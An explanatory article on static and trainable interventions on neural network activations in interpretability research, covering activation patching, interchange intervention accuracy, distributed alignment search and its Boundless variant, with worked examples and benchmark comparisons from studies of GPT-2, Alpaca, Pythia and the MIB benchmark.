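# Trainable and static interventions on neural network internals

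## What is an intervention on a network's internals, and what makes it static or trainable?

In an intervention on a neural network, a researcher changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while it processes an input. The network's weights, which it learned in training and applies to every input, stay the same. If the output also changes, it can depend on the altered activations. Such experiments provide much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs.

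A static intervention, such as setting a neuron to zero, has no learned parameters. A trainable intervention has parameters that an optimiser adjusts until the network's output changes in the way the researcher wants.

### Activations, layers and positions

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use often, splits "The capital of Spain is" into five tokens. The network keeps a vector for each token position, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their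 results to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), which presents a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods on grammar tasks, describes the residual stream as an information bottleneck. After every layer, any information from the input that affects the output must be present in the stream at some token position. Researchers can therefore look for this information at every layer, though it may move between positions from one layer to the next.

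A state is the vector at one layer and position. An intervention's site is the layer and position where it acts, or the set of them if it acts at more than one. After the last layer, the network turns the state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python library of the same name for running interventions, and most of its examples use the prompts "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". Suppose a researcher suspects that, by layer 8, GPT-2 stores the country in the hidden state at the position of the country's name, and wants to test this.

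1. Run the network on the Italy prompt and record the state at layer 8 above "Italy". This is the source run.
2. Start the network on the Spain prompt, the base run, and stop at layer 8.
3. Overwrite the state above "Spain" with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and look at the predicted next token.

If the suspicion is right, the changed run should continue with "Rome". That predicted output is the counterfactual label. An answer of "Madrid" would count against the hypothesis for this site, though it would leave open where the country is. Attention may already have carried it to the final position at some earlier layer, in which case the overwriting came too late. (Readers who open the pyvene code will find the site given as token 3. The library counts from 0, so this is the fourth word.)

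An interchange intervention replaces all or part of a base state with its value from a source run. The version above is whole-state patching, which copies the entire state and involves no training. A researcher can also copy just some of the state's dimensions. Wu and colleagues' first interchange example swaps only three dimensions of one MLP's output.

In the Spain and Italy case, the counterfactual label is the source run's own answer, but the two can differ. Wu and colleagues also give a case with two sources. In the Spain prompt, they replace the state above "capital" with the state above "language" from "The language of Spain is", and the state above "Spain" with the state above "Italy" from the Italian prompt. The hypothesis predicts "Italian", which is not the answer to any of the three prompts, and "Italian" was among the five highest-scoring tokens.

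The source prompt therefore determines what the experiment tests. Changing the country tests for the country, and changing "capital" to "language" tests for the relation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark of interpretability methods, gives the example of a task in which the network must identify which of two people in a sentence received something. If the source prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

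The usual reason for copying states from real runs is that a copied value is one the component would actually take on some input, while a constant or added noise may give it a value it never takes. Terminology for these experiments varies. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a general theory of them, proposes "activation patch" as a synonym of "interchange intervention", but many papers also use "activation patching" for zeroing and adding noise.

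### Two scores

One pair of prompts proves little, so researchers repeat the experiment over many pairs and report one of two scores. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a plain proportion:

IIA = (pairs on which the changed run gives the counterfactual label) / (all pairs tested)

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats an IIA of 100% as a perfect match between the network and the hypothesis. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives 50%. Papers also differ in what they count as giving the label. Usually the label has to be the most likely next token, but *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) counts a pair as a success if the changed run gives the source's answer a higher probability than the base's, even if some other token is more likely than both.

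The other score is the change in log odds between two answers. With p for probabilities in the base run and p′ for those in the changed run, it is

effect = log [p′(Rome) / p′(Madrid)] − log [p(Rome) / p(Madrid)]

An effect of zero means that the intervention did not change the odds between the two answers. This score can disagree with IIA. Suppose the base run gives Madrid a probability of 0.60 and Rome 0.03, and the changed run gives Madrid 0.20 and Rome 0.10. The odds of Rome over Madrid rise tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, so the effect is log 10, or about 2.3. IIA still counts the pair as a failure because Madrid is ahead. Once Rome leads, a stronger intervention cannot improve IIA on that pair, but it can keep raising the log odds without limit.

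### Where the intervention's numbers come from

Write b for the base run's state at the site, s for the source run's state, and h for the state that the researcher puts in place of b. The common static interventions are then

- zeroing: h = 0
- adding noise: h = b + ε, with ε drawn at random
- copying a state: h = s

The researcher still makes choices here, above all the site, but has no parameter to estimate.

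A fitted intervention does have parameters. The researcher computes them from recorded activations, sometimes with labels, and does not run the intervention in order to find them. One of Arora and colleagues' grammar tasks pairs "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", with "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". For each task they take 400 training examples and look for a direction a in the space of states that separates the two classes. Three of the standard recipes are

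- difference of means: a = μ₁ − μ₂, the average state on one class minus the average state on the other
- first principal component: the a of length one that maximises Σ (a·(x − μ))², where x runs over the recorded states and μ is their average. This is the direction in which the states vary most, whatever the reason
- linear probe: p(plural | x) = σ(a·x + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a and c are the values that predict the labels best

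Any of these directions, scaled to length one, can go into the same partial swap:

h = b + (a·s − a·b) a

The product a·b measures how far the base state extends along a. The swap replaces this value with the source's and leaves the part of the base state orthogonal to a unchanged.

A trained intervention gets its parameters from the output. For the partial swap, the optimiser starts with a random a, runs the network with the swap in place, compares the prediction with the counterfactual label, and adjusts a to make the label more probable. It repeats this over the training pairs, in search of

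- a trained subspace: the a that minimises −Σ log p′(counterfactual label)

This is the one-dimensional form of distributed alignment search (DAS), the best-known method of the kind. Two others are

- a trained mask: h = (1 − m) b + m s, applied number by number, with each entry of m trained to a value between 0 and 1
- a trained added vector: h = b + v, with v trained so that the output changes as wanted

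A formula for h alone does not show which kind of intervention it belongs to. The v in the last line could also be a difference of means, which would make the intervention fitted. Whether gradient descent produced the numbers does not matter either. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a state as a long list of mostly inactive features, may have millions of learned parameters. But their standard objective rewards only faithful reconstruction and sparsity, so swapping one of these features is a fitted intervention.

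### What fine-tuning changes instead

Trained interventions, like fine-tuning, use gradient descent on the network's output. Fine-tuning changes the weights, while DAS keeps them fixed and backpropagates through the network's layers to train the intervention's own parameters. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compares an intervention, which updates an activation by h ← h + αd, with a weight edit, which updates the parameters by θ ← θ + αd. Here d is a learned direction and α is a strength. Removing the intervention restores the original network exactly.

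In one case, an intervention on activations is equivalent to a change in weights. Adding the same vector to a layer's output at every position, on every input, has the same effect as changing that layer's bias, which is a weight.

pyvene supports a further combination, interchange intervention training, in which the researcher performs the swap and trains the network's weights until the counterfactual label comes out. This builds a chosen structure into the network. It cannot serve as evidence that the structure was there before.

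### How pyvene draws the line

The terms "static" and "trainable" come from the pyvene paper, whose abstract describes interventions that "can be static or include trainable parameters". An intervention is trainable if it contains parameters for an optimiser to adjust, and static otherwise. The library's documentation, Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.interventions*, lists classes for zeroing, noise, addition and plain copying (the "vanilla" intervention), as well as rotated-space classes for DAS and its variants and classes for masks. A difference of means counts as static because it is already a constant when it is added to a state. This distinction is too coarse for judging evidence, because a direction computed from 400 labelled examples, unlike a zero, was selected using data.

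The library's tutorial, *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), also uses "static" in a second sense, contrasting a "static vector", which is the same for every input, with activations taken from another run. Whole-state patching is not static in this sense, but it is in the paper's, since it has nothing to train.

### Why "supervised or unsupervised" is a different distinction

Much of the literature sorts the same methods by whether they use labels. Arora and colleagues count DAS, linear probes and differences of means as supervised and principal components as unsupervised, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists DAS and probes together under supervised methods. The grouping is correct as far as it goes. But Tanyel and Ayvaz object that it puts side by side a probe, which the researcher fits to the states, and DAS, which the optimiser fits to the effect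 of the intervention. The two questions are independent, and every combination of answers occurs:

| Intervention | Uses labels? | Optimised on the effect? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing, noise, copying a whole state | no | no | static |
| Swap along a principal component | no | no | fitted |
| Swap along a difference of means or a probe's direction | yes | no | fitted |
| Mask trained to keep the network's own output unchanged | no | yes | trained |
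| DAS | yes | yes | trained |

An experiment in the pyvene paper shows that two supervised methods can give very different results on the same task. The prompts have the form "John walked because" or "Sarah walked because", with 47 typically male and 10 typically female names, and Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, always continues with the expected pronoun. Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe and a one-dimensional distributed alignment search (DAS) at every layer and token position. The probe recovered the gender with 100% accuracy at almost every site, while DAS reached a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at far fewer.

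The probe's success shows that the gender can be decoded at a site, but a state can carry information that no later layer uses. DAS tests whether swapping one direction there changes the pronoun, which is much closer to the evidence required for a causal claim. Its low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because they rule out only the single directions that training found.

A high score from a trained intervention is hard to interpret, because an intervention optimised to produce a certain output may produce it by itself, rather than through a feature that the network uses. An intervention chosen by hand carries a different risk, since it may miss that feature. Wu's tutorial takes a low training loss over many examples to mean that the researcher has causal control over the model, but also acknowledges that the representation is "not the original one since its trained".

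## How does training find a feature that no single neuron carries?

A researcher who swaps neurons by hand can miss a variable even in a network with two neurons. The made-up example below is small enough to check on paper.

### A variable spread over two neurons

The network's input sets two variables, a and b, each either −1 or +1. One layer stores them as the state

h = (a + b, a − b)

and the remaining layers compute the output 2a + b from it. In terms of the two neurons, that output is 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

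Suppose a researcher wants to know whether this state holds a as a separate variable, which an intervention could change without changing b. In the base run a = b = −1, so the state is (−2, 0) and the output is −3. In the source run a = b = +1, so the state is (2, 0) and the output is 3. If only a took its value from the source, the network would have a = +1 and b = −1, and the output would be 2 − 1 = 1, which is the counterfactual label. The last column of the table covers the same test for all 16 pairs of base and source that the four possible inputs allow.

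| What the researcher swaps | New state | Output | Pairs with the right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 of 16 |
| Neuron 2 | (−2, 0) | −3 | 4 of 16 |
| Both neurons | (2, 0) | 3 | 8 of 16 |
| The part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | 1 | 16 of 16 |

Each neuron depends on both a and b, so no choice of neurons isolates a. Swapping a single neuron succeeds only when the source is identical to the base. Swapping both neurons is whole-state patching, and it gives 3, the source run's output, because it copies b as well as a. It gives the right answer only when b is the same in both runs.

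The last row uses the partial swap from the previous section. A state's extent along (1, 1)/√2 is (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = √2·a, which does not depend on b. This extent is −√2 in the base run and √2 in the source run, so the swap adds 2√2 times (1, 1)/√2, or (2, 2), to the base state. This changes the state from (−2, 0) to (0, 2). The variable b lies along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2, so the swap does not change it.

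Geiger and colleagues introduce their method with a similar case, a two-neuron network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing only the base's first input with the source's should change the output to "true". Swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false", so a test on neurons alone would reject a correct hypothesis. Undoing the rotation before the swap gives 0.08 and the right output.

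### Distributed alignment search, step by step

In both of these networks, a short calculation gives the right direction. A language model's state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the layers above it are far too complicated for such a calculation, so DAS learns the direction from the effect of the swap.

Training requires a hypothesis in the form of a causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables, any of which the researcher can set by hand to see how the output changes. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied how Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an amount lies in a given price range. One of their causal models has a single intermediate variable, which is true if the amount is above the lower bound. The output is "Yes" if this variable is true and the amount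 is also below the upper bound.

1. Draw a base and a source prompt. In one of their pairs, the base has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and the amount 1.50, and the source has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and the amount 9.50.
2. Run the causal model on the base, with the variable set to its value in the source. The amount 9.50 is above its lower bound, so the variable becomes true. Since 1.50 is below 7.50, the output is "Yes". This is the counterfactual label.
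3. Run the network on both prompts and record the states at the chosen site, h_b for the base and h_s for the source.
4. Multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix R. This describes each state along a new set of perpendicular axes and leaves all lengths and angles as they were.
5. Overwrite the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
6. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to the neurons' own axes, put the result back into the base run and let the remaining layers finish.
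7. Compare the prediction with the counterfactual label, and adjust R to make the label more probable. The network's weights stay frozen.
8. Repeat with the next pairs.

The correct answer to both prompts in this pair is "No". Copying everything relevant from the source would give "No" again, so training on this pair rewards a swap that transfers only one of the two comparisons.

### The update and the loss

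Steps 4 to 6 reduce to one line. Let D be the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and let P be the matrix whose k columns are the first k rows of R. The new state is then

h′ = Rᵀ[D R h_s + (I − D) R h_b] = h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)

Read from right to left, the last expression takes the difference between the two states, projects it onto the k directions in P, and adds the result to the base state. When k = 1, this is the partial swap along one direction. When k equals d, the full size of the state, P Pᵀ is the identity matrix, so the formula replaces the whole base state with the other state and there is nothing left to train.

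The same swap appears in other notations. *ReFT* (2024), which builds a fine-tuning method on it, writes it as b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), where R contains only the k rows that matter. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) mixes the two states as W h_s + (I − W) h_b, where W replaces P Pᵀ.

The loss is the one already given for a single direction, the cross-entropy with the counterfactual label y*, summed over the training pairs:

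L = −Σ log p′(y*)

Papers often describe DAS as maximising IIA. But IIA counts right and wrong answers and does not respond to a small change in R, so the optimiser needs a smooth substitute, and cross-entropy is the usual one. (*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) uses the difference between two logits instead.)

After an ordinary gradient step, the matrix's columns would no longer be at right angles, so the software trains other numbers and computes the matrix from them. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes how PyTorch does this. It takes the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one for which Aᵀ = −A), which is always orthogonal. *In-Context Algebra* multiplies several reflections of the form I − 2vvᵀ, each with its own trained unit vector v.

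### Training on the two-neuron network

In the two-neuron network, a one-dimensional DAS has a single number to learn, the angle of the swapped direction. The output is a number rather than a word, so squared error takes the place of cross-entropy. Let φ be the angle between the trial direction and (1, 1)/√2. Averaged over the 16 pairs, the loss works out to

L = 10 sin² φ

Neuron 1 lies at 45 degrees from the right direction, so a search that starts there has a loss of 5. The slope of the loss is 10 sin 2φ, with φ in radians. With a step size of 0.05, two steps of gradient descent reduce the angle from 45 degrees to about 16 and then to about 1, and the loss falls to 0.79 and then to 0.002. The optimiser uses only the outputs of the changed runs, their labels and the gradient, so it doesn't need the formula for h.

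The search fails from one starting point, exactly 90 degrees, where the trial direction carries only b. The loss is at its highest there, but its slope is zero, so the search does not move. A random start will almost never land on that spot, but in a large network the loss can have many places where the optimiser gets stuck. Wu and colleagues therefore train each Alpaca intervention from three random starts and report the best.

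### How many numbers does DAS train?

A full rotation of a d-dimensional state has d × d entries, but the swap uses only the d × k entries of P. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional subspace in a state of 512 numbers, which takes 512 × 2 = 1,024 parameters to store, compared with 262,144 for the full matrix. In the pyvene example, Wu and colleagues search for a single direction that carries the capital at layer 8 of GPT-2, so P has 768 entries.

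The search has even fewer degrees of freedom than these counts. The swap depends on P only through P Pᵀ, which stays the same if the columns of P rotate within the subspace they span. That leaves k(d − k) free numbers, or one for the two-neuron network. Two training runs can therefore end with quite different matrices that perform the same intervention.

### Boundless DAS: learning how many coordinates to swap

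In the procedure above, the researcher has to fix k before training. Wu and colleagues note in their Alpaca paper that one should in principle train DAS for every k from 1 to 1,024 when the state has 1,024 numbers. That is infeasible, and trying only a few values may miss real structure. Their extension, Boundless DAS, learns k together with the rotation.

The difficulty is that k is a whole number, and gradient descent needs quantities that it can change slightly. Boundless DAS trains a full d × d rotation and assigns to each variable of the causal model the stretch of rotated coordinates between two boundaries, l and u. The boundaries can take any value between 0 and d. Coordinate number i gets the weight

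m_i = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((u − i)/β)

where σ is the same function as in the linear probe. For a single variable, the swap becomes a blend of the two states:

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R h_b + m ∘ R h_s]

The symbol ∘ means elementwise multiplication. A coordinate with a weight near 1 takes its value from the source, and one with a weight near 0 keeps its value from the base. A small shift in a boundary causes a small change in the weights, so the loss also has a gradient with respect to the boundaries.

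The temperature β sets how sharp the boundaries are, and Wu and colleagues lower it from 50 to 0.1 during training. At β = 50, a coordinate ten places inside the upper boundary and far from the lower one has a weight of σ(0.2) = 0.55, while a coordinate ten places outside has 0.45, so the boundary makes little difference at first. At β = 0.1, the weights are practically 1 and 0. For testing, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1, which turns the blend into an ordinary DAS swap with a learned k.

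The paper's stated loss is cross-entropy alone, with no reward for a small subspace. Even so, in a sample of 100 runs on Alpaca, the subspace either shrank to nothing, which the paper interprets as no significant causal role at that site, or settled at 5–10% of the state. For Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 200 to 400 coordinates, far more than the single direction in the two-neuron network. The learned size is an upper bound on the number of coordinates required for the swap, since the optimiser may have kept some that it could have dropped.

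Boundless DAS also trains a much larger matrix than a method with a small P. Its rotation for Alpaca has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, while a single direction has 4,096.

### What the researcher still chooses

DAS scores a hypothesis that researchers must supply. For the price game, Wu and colleagues wrote down four causal models. One checks the lower bound, another checks both bounds, a third uses the distance from the midpoint of the range, and the last treats the range as a single variable. All four solve the game perfectly and predict the same answers on unchanged runs, so researchers can't use Alpaca's ordinary answers to choose between them. The models differ only in the labels they predict after a swap. If the network uses a fifth method, none of the four searches will identify it.

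Researchers must also choose where in the network to train. Mueller and colleagues train at every layer, but only at a few hand-picked token positions. *The Geometry of Metaphor* first finds the position with whole-state patching and then trains there, which takes much less compute than training everywhere. If copying the whole state at a site has no effect, training is unlikely to find a part of it that matters. *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to choose the position.

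The training pairs need the most care. Suppose that in the two-neuron network a and b were equal in every training input. A swap along (2, −1)/√5 would then give the right output on all the training pairs, just as the correct direction does, so both directions would have the same loss. But when a source differs from the base only in b, the output should stay at −3, and the swap along (2, −1)/√5 changes it to 0. The training set therefore has to include pairs in which the other variable changes and the label does not.

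*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for three variables that may determine which pronoun a language model chooses for "the technician": the pronoun used for the technician earlier in the text, the most recent pronoun for anyone, and the stereotype attached to the job. In many sentences, all three lead to the same pronoun. The researchers therefore built three datasets, in each of which two variables agree on a pronoun for the source prompt while the third can differ, so that swapping the third variable has its own label.

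In plain DAS the researcher also sets the rank, k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* swaps half of the state's dimensions throughout, after an initial search in which the number of dimensions made little difference. The choice can matter in other networks. In the two-neuron network, setting k = 2 patches the whole state again, which also transfers b. If k is too low, the swap will miss part of a variable that occupies several dimensions.

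All of this requires a network that can do the task, because otherwise there is no correct behaviour for the causal model to explain. Wu and colleagues tried a range of reasoning tasks on open models and mostly struggled to find any that the models did well. They restricted the width of the price ranges because Alpaca made errors outside those limits, and even within them it got only 85% of the prompts right. Mueller and colleagues discard every pair in which the model gets either prompt wrong.

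### What training costs

Whole-state patching needs only forward runs of the network. DAS adds a training run for every combination of site, causal model and rank. This training is quick on the small networks of the original paper. Geiger and colleagues report that DAS took 502 seconds on a network with 32 neurons in the target layer, compared with 31 seconds for trying 32 hand-made groupings of neurons. An exhaustive search over groups of 16 neurons would take an estimated 600 million seconds, about 19 years, and would still consider only whole neurons.

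Alpaca takes more compute. For each alignment, Wu and colleagues used 20,000 training pairs and about 1.5 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. All their experiments together took roughly two weeks on 16 A100s. The number of entries in the full rotation matrix grows with the square of the state's size. Bloom-176B, an open model with 14,336 numbers per state, would need 205 million entries. Rotating ten of Alpaca's token positions jointly would need about 1.6 billion, which the researchers judged too large to train on an A100.

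Trinley and colleagues faced the same limit. Training at every second layer might still be feasible for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they call a full search over layers infeasible at 32 to 72 billion. For these larger models, they chose the layers using whole-state patching on 200 examples.

Training does not guarantee that the feature will be found. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. The problems in each pair differ in the carry into one column but match in the preceding output digit, and the label differs from the original answer in a single digit. For each of two versions of a model, the researchers trained Boundless DAS from three random starts and kept the best intervention. On new problems, the swap produced the exact counterfactual answer in 1.6%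 of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other.

A search like this may fail because the network does not represent the carry as a separate variable at that site, or because the optimiser stopped at a poor rotation. The network may also represent the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) gives some support to this last explanation, as it reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods. Wu and colleagues therefore do not treat a failed search as proof that the structure is missing.

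## What have trained interventions found that static ones missed?

Trained interventions usually score higher than static or fitted ones at the same site, but a higher score alone doesn't show that the other method missed a feature. The trained method often has other advantages. It may be able to swap along any direction when the other method can only swap whole neurons, use counterfactual labels that the other method doesn't, or have thousands more parameters. The evidence for a missed feature is strongest when the other method used the same labels and a thorough search but still could not produce the predicted outputs.

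### Whole neurons against directions

The earliest DAS results, from 2023, concern a puzzle that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer networks, with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, to compare two pairs of objects. The input is w, x, y and z, each a random vector, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, written (w = x) = (y = z). For example, A, A, B, B gives "true" and A, B, C, C gives "false". The networks solved the task perfectly, even on vectors that had not appeared in training.

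The researchers tested three causal models. The first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. The second has a variable only for the left pair, w = x. The third stores the identity of w and computes everything else in the final step. All three produce the correct output for every input.

To compare with DAS, the researchers ran a brute-force search that slid windows over the neurons of a layer, assigned each variable to a window, and kept the assignment with the highest IIA. For each trained rotation, they also found the closest swap of whole neurons ("closest neurons" in the table). Guessing gives an IIA of about 0.50. The DAS figures are the best over six combinations of layer width and number of swapped coordinates.

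| Causal model | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| | Closest neurons | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| | Brute-force search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Left equality only | DAS | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| | Closest neurons | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| | Brute-force search | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Identity of w | DAS | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| | Closest neurons | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
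| | Brute-force search | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The brute-force search picked its neurons by IIA, so it used the same labels as DAS. In layer 1 it reached an IIA of only 0.60 for the two equalities, while the closest neurons reached 0.73. Both results come from swapping whole neurons, so part of the gap to DAS came from the narrow search. The free choice of basis can explain at most the remaining gap, from 0.73 to 1.00. Another set of neurons might exceed 0.73, though a perfect one seems unlikely.

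The advantage is gone by layer 3, where the brute-force search scores slightly higher for the left equality. This is probably because the network has already combined the two equalities into its answer, so there is no separate variable left to swap.

DAS also had more parameters than the brute-force search, and its scores are for the training pairs, from the best of three random starts. A search that flexible could in principle produce a perfect score under those conditions, but the search for the identity of w was equally flexible and never got past 0.55. Geiger and colleagues also trained DAS on frozen random networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA at all in small ones, and succeeded only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The equality result is therefore good evidence, for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, of a feature that the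 neuron-based search missed.

They then examined what the subspace for w = x contained. With the first rotation fixed, they trained a second one inside the subspace to isolate the identity of w, and its IIA was 0.51 at best. The subspace therefore seems to encode the relation but not the objects.

The same test had a different result on a language task. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses the relation. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9 for two variables, one for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. The closest neurons scored no more than 0.51. (The paper also lists nine brute-force scores for this task, but they match those for the equality task in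 every digit, which looks like a copying error.)

A second rotation then split the supposed entailment variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. DAS had found a subspace that was not visible in individual neurons, but it encoded the two words separately, and the label "entailment" came from the hypothesis being tested.

### Alpaca and the price range

In their Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues trained Boundless DAS at seven of the model's 32 layers, on every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also trained it on the token just before the amount, where the model cannot have made the comparison yet. Their baseline was the same swap with a random rotation instead of a trained one, and they did not include a neuron-based search.

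Random rotations gave an IIA of about 0.50 for the two causal models that check the bounds of the price range, and about 0.60 for the midpoint and whole-range models. The second baseline is higher because swaps under those hypotheses change the correct answer less often. With trained rotations, both bound-checking models reached or exceeded 0.85, which is Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. IIA can exceed accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects one of Alpaca's errors. The other two models peaked at around 0.72, about halfway from their baseline to 0.85.

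The trained rotation's advantage over a random one is weak evidence, because the trained rotation had millions of trainable parameters and access to the counterfactual labels, and the random one had neither. The comparison between hypotheses is more informative. All four searches trained the same kind of rotation on the same network, so if flexibility alone were enough to reach 0.85, the midpoint model should have reached it too. This argument is not conclusive, because a yes-or-no variable may be easier to impose on a network than a continuous one such as a midpoint.

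Wu and colleagues also report that the alignment holds up when the inputs and instructions change, which makes it more likely that Alpaca actually checks the bounds. They did not try swapping neurons or using a difference of means on the same pairs, so it is unknown whether a static method would have missed this.

### Gender in Pythia: fewer sites, not more

In Wu and colleagues' pyvene experiment on gendered pronouns, the trained intervention identified fewer sites than a fitted linear probe, which detected gender at almost every site.

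Both methods used the gender labels and had a similar number of parameters, so the difference must come from their training objectives. The probe only has to separate the states, which is very easy here because only the name in the prompt changes, so a site can take at most 57 states, one per name. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate 57 distinct points, whatever their labels. It would probably also reach 100% on an arbitrary division of the names into two groups, unless it was tested on names it had not seen.

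The probe found gender wherever DAS did, so the experiment does not show that the probe missed a feature. To compare the directions themselves, the researchers would also have had to swap along the probe's direction and measure the IIA.

### Circuits: a trained mask against patching

MIB, the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests many methods on the same data. It covers four open models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, a method must find the components and connections that the network needs for a task. In the causal variable localization track, it must find the part of a state that holds a given variable.

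For circuits, a method scores every connection in the network. The researchers keep the highest-scoring ones, replace all others with their values from a counterfactual input, and compute

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(network) − m(nothing)]

where m is the difference between the logits of two answers, and "nothing" is the network with everything replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole network does. The researchers measure it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and report the area between this curve and 1, so that 0 is the best score.

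The static method here replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which is much faster and also needs no training. The trained method learns a mask over all connections at once, with a penalty for each connection it keeps. Three of the tests cover all these methods. In two, the model has to name the person who receives something ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"), and the third uses multiple-choice questions. Lower scores are better.

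| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

On Qwen-2.5, the trained mask did far better than exact patching. The mask accounts for connections that matter only in combination, which a method that replaces them one by one can miss. But exact patching is slow, and Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may also have lowered its scores. Attribution patching scored at least as well as the mask in all three tests, so training was not necessary to find these connections.

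Results were similar on a network with a known circuit, where each method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The trained mask scored 0.74. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than ranking connections at random, which scored 0.44. The best attribution method scored 0.81.

The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes an open competition on the MIB data. One team used attribution scores as the starting point for training a mask, then averaged the trained scores with those of three attribution methods. On a second metric, which gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer and has no upper limit, this combination scored 2.43 for GPT-2 on the names task, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. For Qwen-2.5 on the same task, the combination and the average of the three attribution methods alone both scored 1.88.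 The organisers saw no clear winner.

### Variables: the same labels, different bases

For the second track, a method supplies an invertible function that describes the state in new coordinates, together with a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. The benchmark swaps those coordinates and measures IIA. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four alternatives:

- the full vector, which is whole-state patching
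- a trained mask that selects neurons, meaning single dimensions of the state
- the same kind of mask over principal components
- the same kind of mask over sparse autoencoder features

The masks learn from the counterfactual labels too, so only the full vector is a static intervention. The comparison between DAS and the mask over neurons is therefore unusually clean. Both methods optimise on the effect of the swap with the same labels, but only DAS can choose its own basis. (With k directions, it also trains k times as many numbers as the mask.)

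The multiple-choice task has two variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source question labels its options W to Z and the second is correct. If a swap transfers only the position, the model should answer "B", the second letter in the base. If it transfers the letter itself, the model should answer "X".

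The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 as percentages. The first number in each cell is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Method | Position | Letter | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
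| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

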